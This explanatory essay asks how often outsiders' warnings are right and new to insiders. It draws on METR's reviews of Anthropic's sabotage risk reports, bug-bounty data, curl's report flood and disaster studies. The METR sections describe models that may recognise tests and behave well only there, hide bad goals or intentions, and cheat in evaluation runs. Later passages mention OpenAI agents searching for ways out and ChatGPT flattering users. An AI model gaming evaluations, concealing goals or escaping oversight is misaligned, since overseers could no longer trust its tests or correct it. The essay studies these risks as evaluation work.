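Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report in October 2025. It defined sabotage risk as the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by hiding weaknesses in code or distorting safety research. The report covered models already in public use, and Anthropic described it as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* called it the first time a developer had produced something like a safety case for a model, though DeepMind had published one five months earlier.

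Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued mainly that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts Anthropic's conclusion and its claim about complex tasks, and mostly accepts the other two claims. Anthropic had argued that a model would have to plan any deception in its written reasoning, where people could see it. METR answered that simple deceptions might need no written planning. For example, a model might learn to recognise tests and behave well in them almost automatically. That would also weaken Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals, because much of it came from tests.

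METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such penalties might teach a model to hide bad intentions rather than give them up. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

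An earlier draft of METR's review contained six significant and 17 minor objections, and the final version contained three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 had been dropped. METR calls an objection significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the overall conclusion. It calls an objection critical if it threatens the conclusion, but has not used that label in any of its reviews of Anthropic.

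METR could not verify everything it heard. It wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what individual employees believed, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR acknowledged that it had taken many answers on trust and that a developer could game the process.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised to write such reports because it expected its future models to come close to a threshold for doing AI research autonomously, according to a company statement quoted by NDTV (2026).

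The new report again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The 2025 report began with what the model could not do, while the new one relied more on evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals and could not have hidden any from Anthropic's tests. It also argued that the model was too limited to take ambitious harmful actions under the company's security and monitoring.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the overall conclusion but says METR is "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden bad goals. The model might recognise the tests as artificial, and outside testing had found misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring the model's abilities, METR caught it cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though METR had not used identical methods for the two models.

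METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence on launch day. METR began its official review on 11 February, and Anthropic had planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, so the review could not have influenced the initial release. METR's agreement in March therefore does not mean the evidence was good enough at launch.

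METR shared a draft of its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) with Anthropic on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. The final review drops two significant and six minor objections. One significant objection was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of bad goals, when other stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not specified which abilities sabotage would require, so nobody could test whether the model had them. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals.

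An appendix lists the objections that METR dropped but rarely describes how Anthropic revised its text, so readers cannot tell whether the company added evidence or weakened its claim. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the February version, which shows how good Anthropic's argument was before METR helped improve it.

One objection that remained after the revision concerned a missing condition. In 2025 Anthropic had stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report left this condition out, and anyone could have noticed the omission by comparing the two public documents.

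### The survey of sixteen employees

In May 2026 METR published a review of the automated research section of another Anthropic document, its broader risk report of February 2026. If AI models could do research without people, they might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or its less capable models would cause a catastrophe this way.

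Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

Anthropic had disclosed in an earlier document that five of the 16 employees first gave more worrying answers. Three thought the model would probably reach this level, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In March, METR objected that these conversations might have put pressure on the employees, but accepted that all five had changed their answers.

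For the May review, Anthropic gave METR more details, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 noes and one missing answer. METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

Even 16 clear answers would have shown little, because the lowest available option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same option as 16 who thought it was almost zero. The wording may also have influenced people, since the survey included a statement that it was one of the main inputs to the decision and a reference to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also objected that AI might speed up research dangerously before it could replace every researcher. For example, it might carry out all the experiments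 while people still chose the overall direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops one significant and one minor objection. METR expected Anthropic to report the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate without making the survey better evidence.

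### What access changed

The table sorts some of the reviewers' points by what the companies already knew or had said.

| Point | Company | What the company knew or had said |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may supervise AI less closely than people | DeepMind | Already stated in the safety case |
| Five employees first gave more worrying answers | Anthropic | Already stated in another public document |
| Why Opus 4.6 refused less safety research than earlier models | Anthropic | Answered privately |
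| How well Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape testing | Anthropic | Answered privately (the score was low), then added to the report |
| Whether training tasks rewarded seeking power | Anthropic | Largely answered privately |
| One employee never answered the survey question | Anthropic | Had the information but miscounted |
| Training may have discouraged the model from revealing bad intentions | Anthropic | New: its first answer had been wrong |
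| A model's surroundings may supply the awareness it lacks | DeepMind | Not in the safety case; its private view is unknown |

Only the point about training was clearly new to Anthropic. Some of METR's criticisms of the company's reasoning may also have been new, but Anthropic's internal reviewers had examined the reports too, and METR does not say which objections they had already raised. It is even harder to tell what was new to DeepMind, because Barrett and colleagues could see only what the company had published, not what its staff had considered.

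Anthropic's private answers to METR quickly eased some concerns but raised others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. Learning that staff had given those tasks a basic check by hand removed much of METR's concern. Anthropic also told METR that one experiment had methodological flaws and had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden tasks. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors.

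Without such answers, Barrett's team spent much of its time trying to work out what DeepMind might have meant. They wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information.

Access also came with conditions. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews. METR reworded one minor point about the model's training at the company's request, said the change did not affect its main conclusions, and wants to end the veto. It also organised its reviews around Anthropic's claims. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the dangers themselves before reading the developer's list, so that they do not just adopt its view of the problem. Reviewers with full access could do this too. There are too few reviews, by two teams at two companies, to separate the effects of access from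 those of using different reviewers and documents.

METR has since tried deeper access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with four companies, and its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes placing a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks.

Later events gave some support to METR's suspicion in March that Anthropic's models had misbehaved in ways the company had not detected. The January intrusion was already in Anthropic's records by then, but staff did not find it until August, though the model involved may not have been Opus 4.6. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in August because of its cybersecurity incidents, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not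 done so when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

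## How often outside warnings are new and right

The cases described so far are too unusual to show the base rate for ordinary objections, which is the share of all objections of a certain kind that prove right. Software makers keep the best records for estimating such a rate, though even theirs have large gaps.

The answer also depends on which rate a study measures. Suppose outsiders send a company 100 reports in a year. Twenty describe real faults, five of which the staff had already found. The staff also find 40 faults that outsiders didn't report. Then 20% of the outside reports are right, and 15% are right and new. Outsiders are first to find 15 of the 60 faults found that year, or 25%. Readers who see only the last figure can't tell how many outside reports were wrong.

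### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment that a software maker offers to outsiders who report security flaws. Companies typically pay nothing if someone has already reported the flaw.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid 501 bounties for Chrome, totaling about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190 for Firefox, totaling about $570,000. The rewarded reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Outsiders found a substantial share of the flaws even though both browsers had professional security teams. But the percentages exclude reports the companies rejected.

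*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers a larger set of reports, up to September 2022, and also includes only valid ones. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 1,837 of the 6,066 for Firefox. About 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports duplicated earlier ones.

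A duplicate can mean two very different things. If the company's staff reported the flaw first, the insiders already knew about it. If another outsider reported it first, outsiders found the flaw twice, possibly before any insider did. The totals don't separate these cases, but they do set a limit. Chromium had 3,905 duplicates. Even if outsiders had filed all of them, they would make up only

3,905 / 12,221 ≈ 32%

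of the outsiders' valid reports. At least 68% of those reports were therefore the first on record. For Firefox the same calculation guarantees only 31%.

Staff and outsiders also tend to find different things. In Chromium, staff most often found programs reading or writing outside the memory set aside for them, while outsiders most often found programs using memory they had already released. Outsiders also reported more of the critical flaws. Some of the difference comes from where people look, since 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in general use, compared with 50% of the staff's. Still, the difference is a reason to expect that a competent outsider will sometimes notice something a competent insider has missed.

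### How often two people find the same flaw

Someone who spots a serious problem may assume that others have spotted it too. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, tested this by counting how many known software flaws at least two parties had reported independently, one of which could be the software's maker. They included only high- or critical-severity flaws, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones.

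| Software | Period | Flaws | Share reported by two or more parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | | 2,679 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave higher figures, which Naked Security, a security news site, reported as 15% to 20%. The researchers had trusted the "duplicate" label in Chromium's database, but Google's automatic testing software had generated many of those duplicates. The researchers then checked the records by hand and lowered their estimates.

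A RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, also from 2017, produced a lower figure from a small private collection of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. According to Herr and colleagues, an average of 5.76% of these flaws became public through someone else's discovery within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that these figures don't measure how often a second party finds a flaw and also keeps it secret. Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections.

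These low rates suggest that most serious flaws have only one known finder, so it is risky to assume that someone else has reported a particular flaw. But the records miss much of what insiders know. In March 2012, for example, two outsiders reported the same Chrome flaw a week apart. In April, a member of Chrome's security team commented that Google had also found it internally. Without the second outsider's report, Herr and colleagues would have counted the flaw as having a single finder.

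OpenSSL's records have a similar gap. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found Heartbleed, one of the most serious flaws in the library's history, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only the researcher.

The largest gap in bug records is flaws that insiders fix before release. People at Cisco, Apple and several open-source projects told Herr and colleagues that such fixes may go unrecorded. An outsider who later thinks of the same attack will try it, see it fail and report nothing. Bug records therefore leave out many cases that insiders had anticipated. The records show how often people are right after they have decided a problem is worth reporting. An objection that someone thinks of while reading about a product, and never tests, is probably right much less often.

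Obvious objections are more likely to be duplicates. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that other people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down. The researchers suggest that less severe flaws are easier to find. But Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered critical browser flaws unusually often, perhaps because the bounties for them are larger. They also found that most rediscoveries came soon after the first report, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number can stay hidden for years.

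### The flood of reports at curl

The curl project publishes figures for all the reports it receives, which helps show how many warnings are wrong. Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations and is maintained by a small team led by Daniel Stenberg. In 2024, the team confirmed a security flaw in roughly 15% of the reports it received.

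During 2025, people began submitting many AI-written reports that nobody had checked. Many described flaws that didn't exist. In a talk in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that this "AI slop" made up 30–70% of submissions, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. He had asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN, a news site about free software, they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

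The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that the slop had stopped being a problem, although nearly every report still involved AI. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. Closing the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but people from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which suggests better AI tools were a large part of the reason.

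The same percentage now represents many more real flaws. Reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In April Stenberg expected to publish nearly 50 flaws during the year, but his *Actual curl rewrites in rust* reports that the team had confirmed 81 by November. The maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all security reports, correct or not, for the whole of July.

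A report can also be right about a fault but wrong about how much it matters. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw. The team confirmed another 15–16% as security flaws, so nearly 60% of reports identified something worth fixing. The rest included mistakes and duplicates, but Stenberg doesn't give separate figures for these.

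In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl a list of 45 supposed security flaws. The team judged them as follows:

- Five were security flaws.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but correctly identified a security flaw in only five (11%). The team had recently become stricter about what it counted as a security flaw, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15–16%. These percentages also don't measure how important each finding was. In September an Anthropic employee using the same scanner had reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time.

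### Health and environmental warnings

Researchers studying chemicals, medicines and pollution have mostly collected cases in which regulators acted or should have acted. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series by the European Environment Agency, describes hazards such as asbestos, for which evidence of harm existed long before governments responded adequately. The series is useful for studying why authorities ignore correct warnings, but it can't show how many warnings are correct, because the editors chose cases that had turned out to be real hazards.

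In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues studied cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and concluded that few of them were. This is evidence against the claim that regulators often act on imaginary dangers, especially since the critics had an incentive to pick the best examples.

It would be a mistake to conclude that nearly all warnings are right. The list came mainly from hazards that regulators had taken seriously, and a warning normally has to survive some scrutiny before that happens. Suppose that people raise 1,000 warnings. Regulators act on 100 of them, of which 90 are correct, and dismiss 900, of which 45 are correct. Then 90% of the warnings behind regulations are right, but the share for all warnings is only

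(90 + 45) / 1,000 = 13.5%.

Nobody has a list of the 900 warnings that regulators dismissed. Some warnings are also hard to classify because they have been neither proven nor disproven.

### Reports about AI systems

AI developers and independent organisations have set up many channels for reporting problems with AI models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of these channels and consulted 49 experts, then built a single form that can send a report to several organisations at once.

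They did not measure how many reports were valid, new or duplicates. They leave their form's effects on reporting rates, and on how efficiently organisations sort reports, for future research. A count would be difficult now because the 12 systems accept different kinds of problem and ask for different information. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Many people who discover a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, post it on social media instead of reporting it, so a developer's own count would miss these cases.

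Reports about AI are also harder to verify than reports about ordinary software. The curl team can run a short program to check whether a reported flaw appears. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw as something that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Two people can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it violated an implicit policy.

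The expert reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety documents don't show how often outside warnings are new and right either. There are only a few reviews, and specialists who have weeks or months probably raise better objections than ordinary users.

### A reasonable starting estimate

For a specific report of a security flaw in mature software, a reasonable first estimate is a 10–15% chance that it is both right and new to the insiders. The top of the range is roughly curl's confirmed share, on the assumption that none of the confirmed reports were duplicates. If 32% were duplicates, the most that Chromium's records allow, the figure would be

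15.5% × 0.68 ≈ 10.5%.

The chance that the report has found something worth fixing, even if it isn't a security flaw, is more like 50–60%. These figures depend heavily on one project and assume that the reporter has at least tried to demonstrate the problem.

The share of outside warnings that are both new and right should be lower where reports take almost no effort to write, as the curl project found in 2025, or where insiders have spent years removing the easy faults. It should be higher where reporters have relevant skills and can test the product, or where the product is new and few people have examined it. An official who sees only warnings that have passed a first review should also expect a higher share than someone who reads every warning that comes in.

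The 10–15% figure comes from another field, so for AI it is a guess. It may be too low for reports of bad behaviour that anyone can reproduce in a new model, and too high for claims about a company's private safety work, which outsiders can't test. It is only a starting point, to be raised or lowered according to the evidence about the particular objection.

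## What separates real anticipation from assumed anticipation

A base rate covers a whole class of objections, so an outsider judging a single objection needs to know what distinguishes insiders who have dealt with a problem from those who have not.

### The seven cases compared

The encryption standards have two rows in the table because IBM's tables for DES and the NSA's random number generator, Dual_EC, turned out so differently. The collider row covers only strangelets. Several entries are simplified and debatable.

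| Case | Analysis before the objection | Assumptions and numbers | Independent check | Effect on a decision | In the insiders' own field | Secrecy | Cost of acting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Very likely | Yes | None outside the programme | Let the test go ahead | Yes | High | Very high | Handled |
| Strangelets at RHIC | No | Yes, afterwards | Partial | Helped to justify the launch | Physics yes, acceptable risk no | Low | High | Partly handled |
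| DES tables | Yes, by 1974 | Yes | The NSA, in private | Shaped the design | Yes | High | Low | Handled |
| Dual_EC | Yes, by 2004 | Few | None | An optional appendix | Yes | High | Low | Known but not acted on |
| Fukushima tsunami | Yes, in 2008 | Yes | Unfinished | None in time | Yes, for the engineers | High | High | Known but not acted on |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Testers' impressions | No | None | None | Yes | Moderate | Low | Known but not acted on |
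| Hugging Face intrusion | Scattered alerts | No | None beforehand | Repairs to one service | Yes | Moderate | Low | Partly known, not acted on |
| AI safety documents | Often | Some | Yes | Often unclear | Mostly | Moderate | Varied | Partly handled |

Whether the analysis affected a decision matches the outcome most closely. IBM's designers chose different tables because of what they knew, while TEPCO kept its old design height. This is partly true by definition, since real anticipation requires that the analysis shaped what the insiders did. The test is still useful because outsiders can often see a decision but not the analysis behind it. Nobody outside TEPCO knew about the 15.7-metre estimate, but anyone could have asked whether the company was building a higher wall.

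The atmosphere case is harder to interpret because the physicists' answer allowed them to do what they already wanted to do. Their decision would have looked the same if they had never done the calculation. An unwelcome answer is a much better test of insiders. IBM's designers passed that test, but the tables were easy to change because no one had built equipment around them yet. None of the seven cases shows insiders making an expensive change because of their own early analysis, though that may only be because such changes rarely become famous.

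An analysis dated before the harm shows that insiders had seen the problem, but not that they acted on it. TEPCO and NIST both had relevant documents years in advance. Stated assumptions and numbers don't prove action either. TEPCO's figure of 15.7 metres is one of the most specific in the table, yet TEPCO failed to act on it.

Independent checks don't distinguish the handled problems from the others well either, since neither of the two handled problems had a public independent check at the time. But such checks did improve the insiders' work. Brookhaven's panel stopped calling its limits comfortable after Kent's criticism, and Anthropic corrected its account of training after METR's questions.

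Secrecy, expertise and ease of acting had almost no relation to the outcome. Secrecy was high for both the good tables and the apparently rigged generator. Nearly all the objections lay within the insiders' own field, so expertise helps to explain why they noticed a problem but not whether they fixed it. Ease of acting didn't help much either, since OpenAI could have delayed the update that made its model flatter users, or paused a hacking test, far more easily than TEPCO could have built a breakwater.

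The features worth looking for, roughly in order of importance, are therefore:

1. The insiders changed a design, a date or a limit because of the analysis, or had committed themselves to doing so if the result was bad.
2. The analysis addresses the specific objection and is older than it.
3. The finding reached someone with the power to stop or change the project.
4. The analysis gives its assumptions and numbers, so that another person could find a mistake in it.
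5. Someone who was free to disagree checked it, and the insiders answered or corrected what that person found.

The third feature has no column in the table, but it matters in two of the AI cases. The leaders who handled OpenAI's outage on 5 July did not know about the message boards, and the worries of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone were apparently never part of the formal review.

### Why insiders miss things

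The sociologist Barry Turner looked for common patterns in the official inquiries into three British disasters. In 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. In 1968 a train hit a heavy lorry on a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, and in 1973 a fire destroyed the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) argued that each disaster had an "incubation" period in which signs of danger built up unnoticed. Four of the seven common features he listed are especially relevant to outside objections.

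One reason insiders miss risks is a rigid belief about where danger lies. Mining engineers thought of mines as dangerous below ground and paid little attention to the waste heaps above. The Aberfan tribunal compared many of its witnesses to moles "being asked about the habits of birds", a phrase that Johnes also recalls in *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster*. TEPCO made a similar omission before 2008, when every calculation by its standard method left out the trench off Fukushima. In a passage quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, Turner suggested that organisations coordinate their decision-makers partly by getting them all to neglect the same things.

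Another feature is what Turner called a decoy, a lesser problem that distracts people from the larger one. After a slide at Aberfan in 1963, the National Coal Board, which ran the mine, blamed tailings, a fine waste that behaves like quicksand when wet. It stopped adding tailings to the heap, and the managers believed they had removed the hazard. But they kept piling ordinary waste on top of a spring. The villagers had a decoy too. According to EBSCO, they worried more about floods than about a collapse. At OpenAI, the decoy was the service that crashed on 4 July 2026. Responders repaired it while the agents kept searching for ways out. Decoys are hard to detect from outside because insiders can truthfully report that they fixed something.

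The Hixon crash is a clear example of the third feature, disregard of outsiders' complaints. In November 1966 a lorry belonging to the haulage firm Robert Wynn and Sons got stuck on an automatic crossing and narrowly escaped a train. The firm wrote to British Railways that the crossing gave too little warning. A manager replied that the hazard was "of your firm's making", and the firm let the matter drop. Fourteen months later a train hit another of its lorries on the crossing at Hixon, and eleven people died. The lorry was 148 feet long and moving at about 2 miles per hour, so it needed roughly a minute to get across. An approaching train set off the warning lights from 1,000 yards away, a distance it would cover in 27 seconds at 75 miles per hour.

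NIST was more polite to the critics of Dual_EC in 2007, but it also answered a slightly different objection from the one they raised. The critics had shown that a backdoor was possible, and NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the key to one.

Organisations can also dismiss warnings from their own people. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, argued that managers of the North Sea oil platform that exploded in July 1988 had treated workers and their unions as outsiders whose warnings did not count. Two union safety representatives had resigned in 1983 because they thought the platform's safety committee was useless. Even a facilities engineering manager had reportedly warned the company, four months before the explosion, that the platform's fire defences were useless. Tombs wrote before the official inquiry had reported and relied heavily on newspapers, so some of these details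 are less certain than those about Aberfan or Hixon. But the general point applies to TEPCO's tsunami engineers and OpenAI's testers, who had access to the insiders' information but no power to decide what to do about it.

The last of the four is scattered information. Before the crash at Hixon, the haulage firm's directors knew that automatic crossings gave little warning but never gave their drivers instructions about them. British Railways had sent leaflets to local police stations, yet the two officers escorting the lorry didn't know how short the warning was. The driver assumed the crossing was safe because the police car had gone over it. Together, these people knew enough to prevent the crash. Similarly, different people at OpenAI saw different signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face.

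Bad news can also fail to reach senior managers. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* lists this among Turner's explanations, and it fits Okuyama's finding that concern about the tsunami was lower at each higher level of TEPCO.

### When insiders know and still do nothing

Turner's four features explain best why people fail to recognise a danger. They explain less about the meeting of July 2008, where TEPCO's managers had the engineers' calculation and a list of possible defences in front of them. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, separates three problems that are useful here:

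- In a blind spot, people do not recognise a warning because it doesn't fit what they believe.
- In risk denial, they register the warning but discount it.
- In a structural impediment, some people recognise the warning, but the organisation's rules and roles prevent an effective response.

One of Choo's examples of risk denial is the painkiller Vioxx. In a 2000 trial by its maker, Merck, heart attacks and strokes were four times as common with Vioxx as with another drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, so the difference didn't show that Vioxx was harmful. This was a specific answer to the objection, and it could have been right. But the trial could not distinguish a harmful Vioxx from a protective naproxen, and Merck did not take up a call for more studies. In a 2004 trial, heart attacks and strokes were twice as common with Vioxx as with a placebo. Merck then withdrew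 the drug, which more than 80 million people had taken.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an example of the third problem. After foam struck its wing during the launch in 2003, engineers and managers made three requests for pictures of the damage. Mission managers cancelled all three, partly because the requests had not gone through the proper channels. They also doubted that foam could be a serious threat and worried about delays. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

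An outsider's question can help with a blind spot, because the insiders may not have considered the problem. It helps much less with risk denial, because the insiders will already have an answer. The outsider should then ask what result would show that the answer is wrong, and whether anyone has looked for it. In Merck's case, looking for that result would have required a comparison with a placebo.

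### How much a piece of evidence should change an estimate

Suppose an outsider starts with a 70% chance that the insiders have handled an objection. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative and don't come from the seven cases or the figures on bug reports.

What matters is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when insiders have handled a problem than when they have not. If the outsider asks a direct question and gets no answer, and silence has a 30% chance if the problem was handled and an 80% chance if it wasn't, the new estimate is

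(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 47%.

The same formula gives the other results in the table.

| What the outsider learns | Chance of this if handled | Chance of this if not handled | New estimate that it was handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insiders have a specific analysis from before the objection | 50% | 5% | 96% |
| The insiders knew about the problem | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| A firm that usually answers stays silent | 30% | 80% | 47% |
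| A secretive agency stays silent | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The analysis greatly raises the estimated probability that the insiders handled the problem because it is ten times more likely if they did than if they didn't. Awareness is much weaker evidence, because insiders who neglect a problem often know about it too, as at TEPCO and OpenAI. The secretive agency's silence doesn't change the estimate, because the agency would have said nothing whether or not it had handled the problem.

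The order of the evidence doesn't matter. If a firm's silence lowers the estimate to 47% and the firm then produces an analysis that predates the objection, the estimate rises to 90%. A second document by the same team should add much less than the first, because it probably repeats the same assumptions. The estimate concerns only whether the insiders dealt with the objection. Even a careful analysis may be flawed, as with the safety arguments for the collider.

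A reply that avoids the objection should count as no reply. The railway manager wrote to the haulage firm about whose fault the near miss was, not whether a slow lorry had time to cross. TEPCO's representative answered Okamura's question about a tsunami by talking about earthquake shaking. In both cases, the reply gave the outsider good reason to worry more.

Insiders' confident denials also deserve little weight if they would have made them whether or not they knew of the risk. Within days of the Aberfan disaster, the Coal Board's chairman, Lord Robens, publicly claimed that nobody could have known about the spring under the heap (AGU, 2016), but maps had shown it since 1874. According to McLean's *Lessons from the Aberfan Disaster and its Aftermath* (2009), the Board then refused at the inquiry to admit a liability that it had accepted in private.

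### When it is worth asking

Even an outsider who believes that the insiders have probably handled a problem may have good reason to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of neglect × loss from neglect > cost of asking.

Suppose neglecting a fault would cause an average loss of $10 million, and asking about it takes $2,000 of everyone's time. If we are 96% confident that the insiders handled it, the chance of neglect is 4% and the expected loss is $400,000. Asking would prevent that loss if it always led to a repair. If only one question in 20 did, the benefit would still be $20,000, ten times the cost. For a minor fault with a loss of $10,000, the expected loss would be only $400, so the question would not be worth asking. But if the firm's silence had raised the chance of neglect to 53%, the expected loss would be $5,300, and a second question would be worth asking even about the minor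 fault, provided the firm was likely to respond to it.

The haulage firm stopped asking when it should have pressed harder. It could have taken its complaint to the government's railway inspectors, who had promoted the automatic crossings. It could also have told its own drivers to telephone the signalman before crossing, without having to persuade anyone at British Railways. Outsiders can often take a simple precaution like this while they wait for an answer.

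Asking insiders a question takes up their time as well as the asker's. The curl project stopped accepting security reports for a month because its maintainers could not keep up. If 1,000 people each send a company the same question and every reply costs $200, the company spends $200,000 and learns about one objection. It would do better to publish an answer once, and people should look for one before they write.

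### Weaknesses of the list

Seven famous cases are a poor sample, and several of them became famous because the insiders failed. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objects in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner* that accident investigators study the failures but never the similar systems that kept working. Turner went on to study 84 British accident reports, according to Choo, but more accident reports don't solve this problem, because plenty of organisations with rigid beliefs and scattered information may never have had a disaster.

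With so few cases, a feature can also match the outcomes by luck. Only two of the eight rows in the comparison are fully handled. There are 28 ways to choose two rows out of eight, so a feature that appeared in two rows at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of picking out exactly those two. If someone tried seven such features, the chance that at least one would match is

1 − (27/28)⁷ ≈ 22%.

A perfect match in such a small table would prove little, even though the real features are neither random nor independent. The reasons for expecting a feature to matter are more important. For example, a finding can't affect a decision if it never reaches anyone with the authority to decide.

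Hindsight can also distort such a table. Anyone who fills it in already knows how each case ended, and may describe a vague worry as a clear warning because a disaster followed. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge they didn't have. Tombs replies that it is "equally easy to be unwise after an event" by insisting that the warnings were nothing out of the ordinary. Both are right, so each case has to be judged on evidence from the time. TEPCO's engineers had called stronger measures "indispensable" in 2008, which can't be hindsight. OpenAI's alert of 27 June is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts its staff had correctly ignored. A fairer test of the list would be to apply it to current objections, write down the predictions and see whether they come true.

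The list may also stop working once insiders know about it. A company that wants to look careful can write a dated analysis with numbers in it and hire a friendly reviewer. If half of careful firms and 5% of careless ones have such a document, finding one raises the estimated probability that a firm is careful from 70% to 96%. If 25% of careless firms learn to produce one, the estimate rises only to 82%, and if they produce them as often as careful firms do, it stays at 70%. Outside pressure can make this worse. Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) warns that a climate of blame and accountability encourages organisations to respond to warnings often but less meaningfully.

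An honest risk report can also fail because nobody acts on it. In 1994 the internal auditors of Barings, a British bank, reported that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was running both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. They recommended splitting the jobs. Several of the bank's most senior executives saw the report, but by February 1995 nobody had acted on it, and Leeson's unauthorised trades had lost about $1 billion and ruined the bank. An outsider who asked whether Barings had audited its Singapore office would have been reassured to hear, accurately, that it had, without learning that the problem the auditors found was still there.

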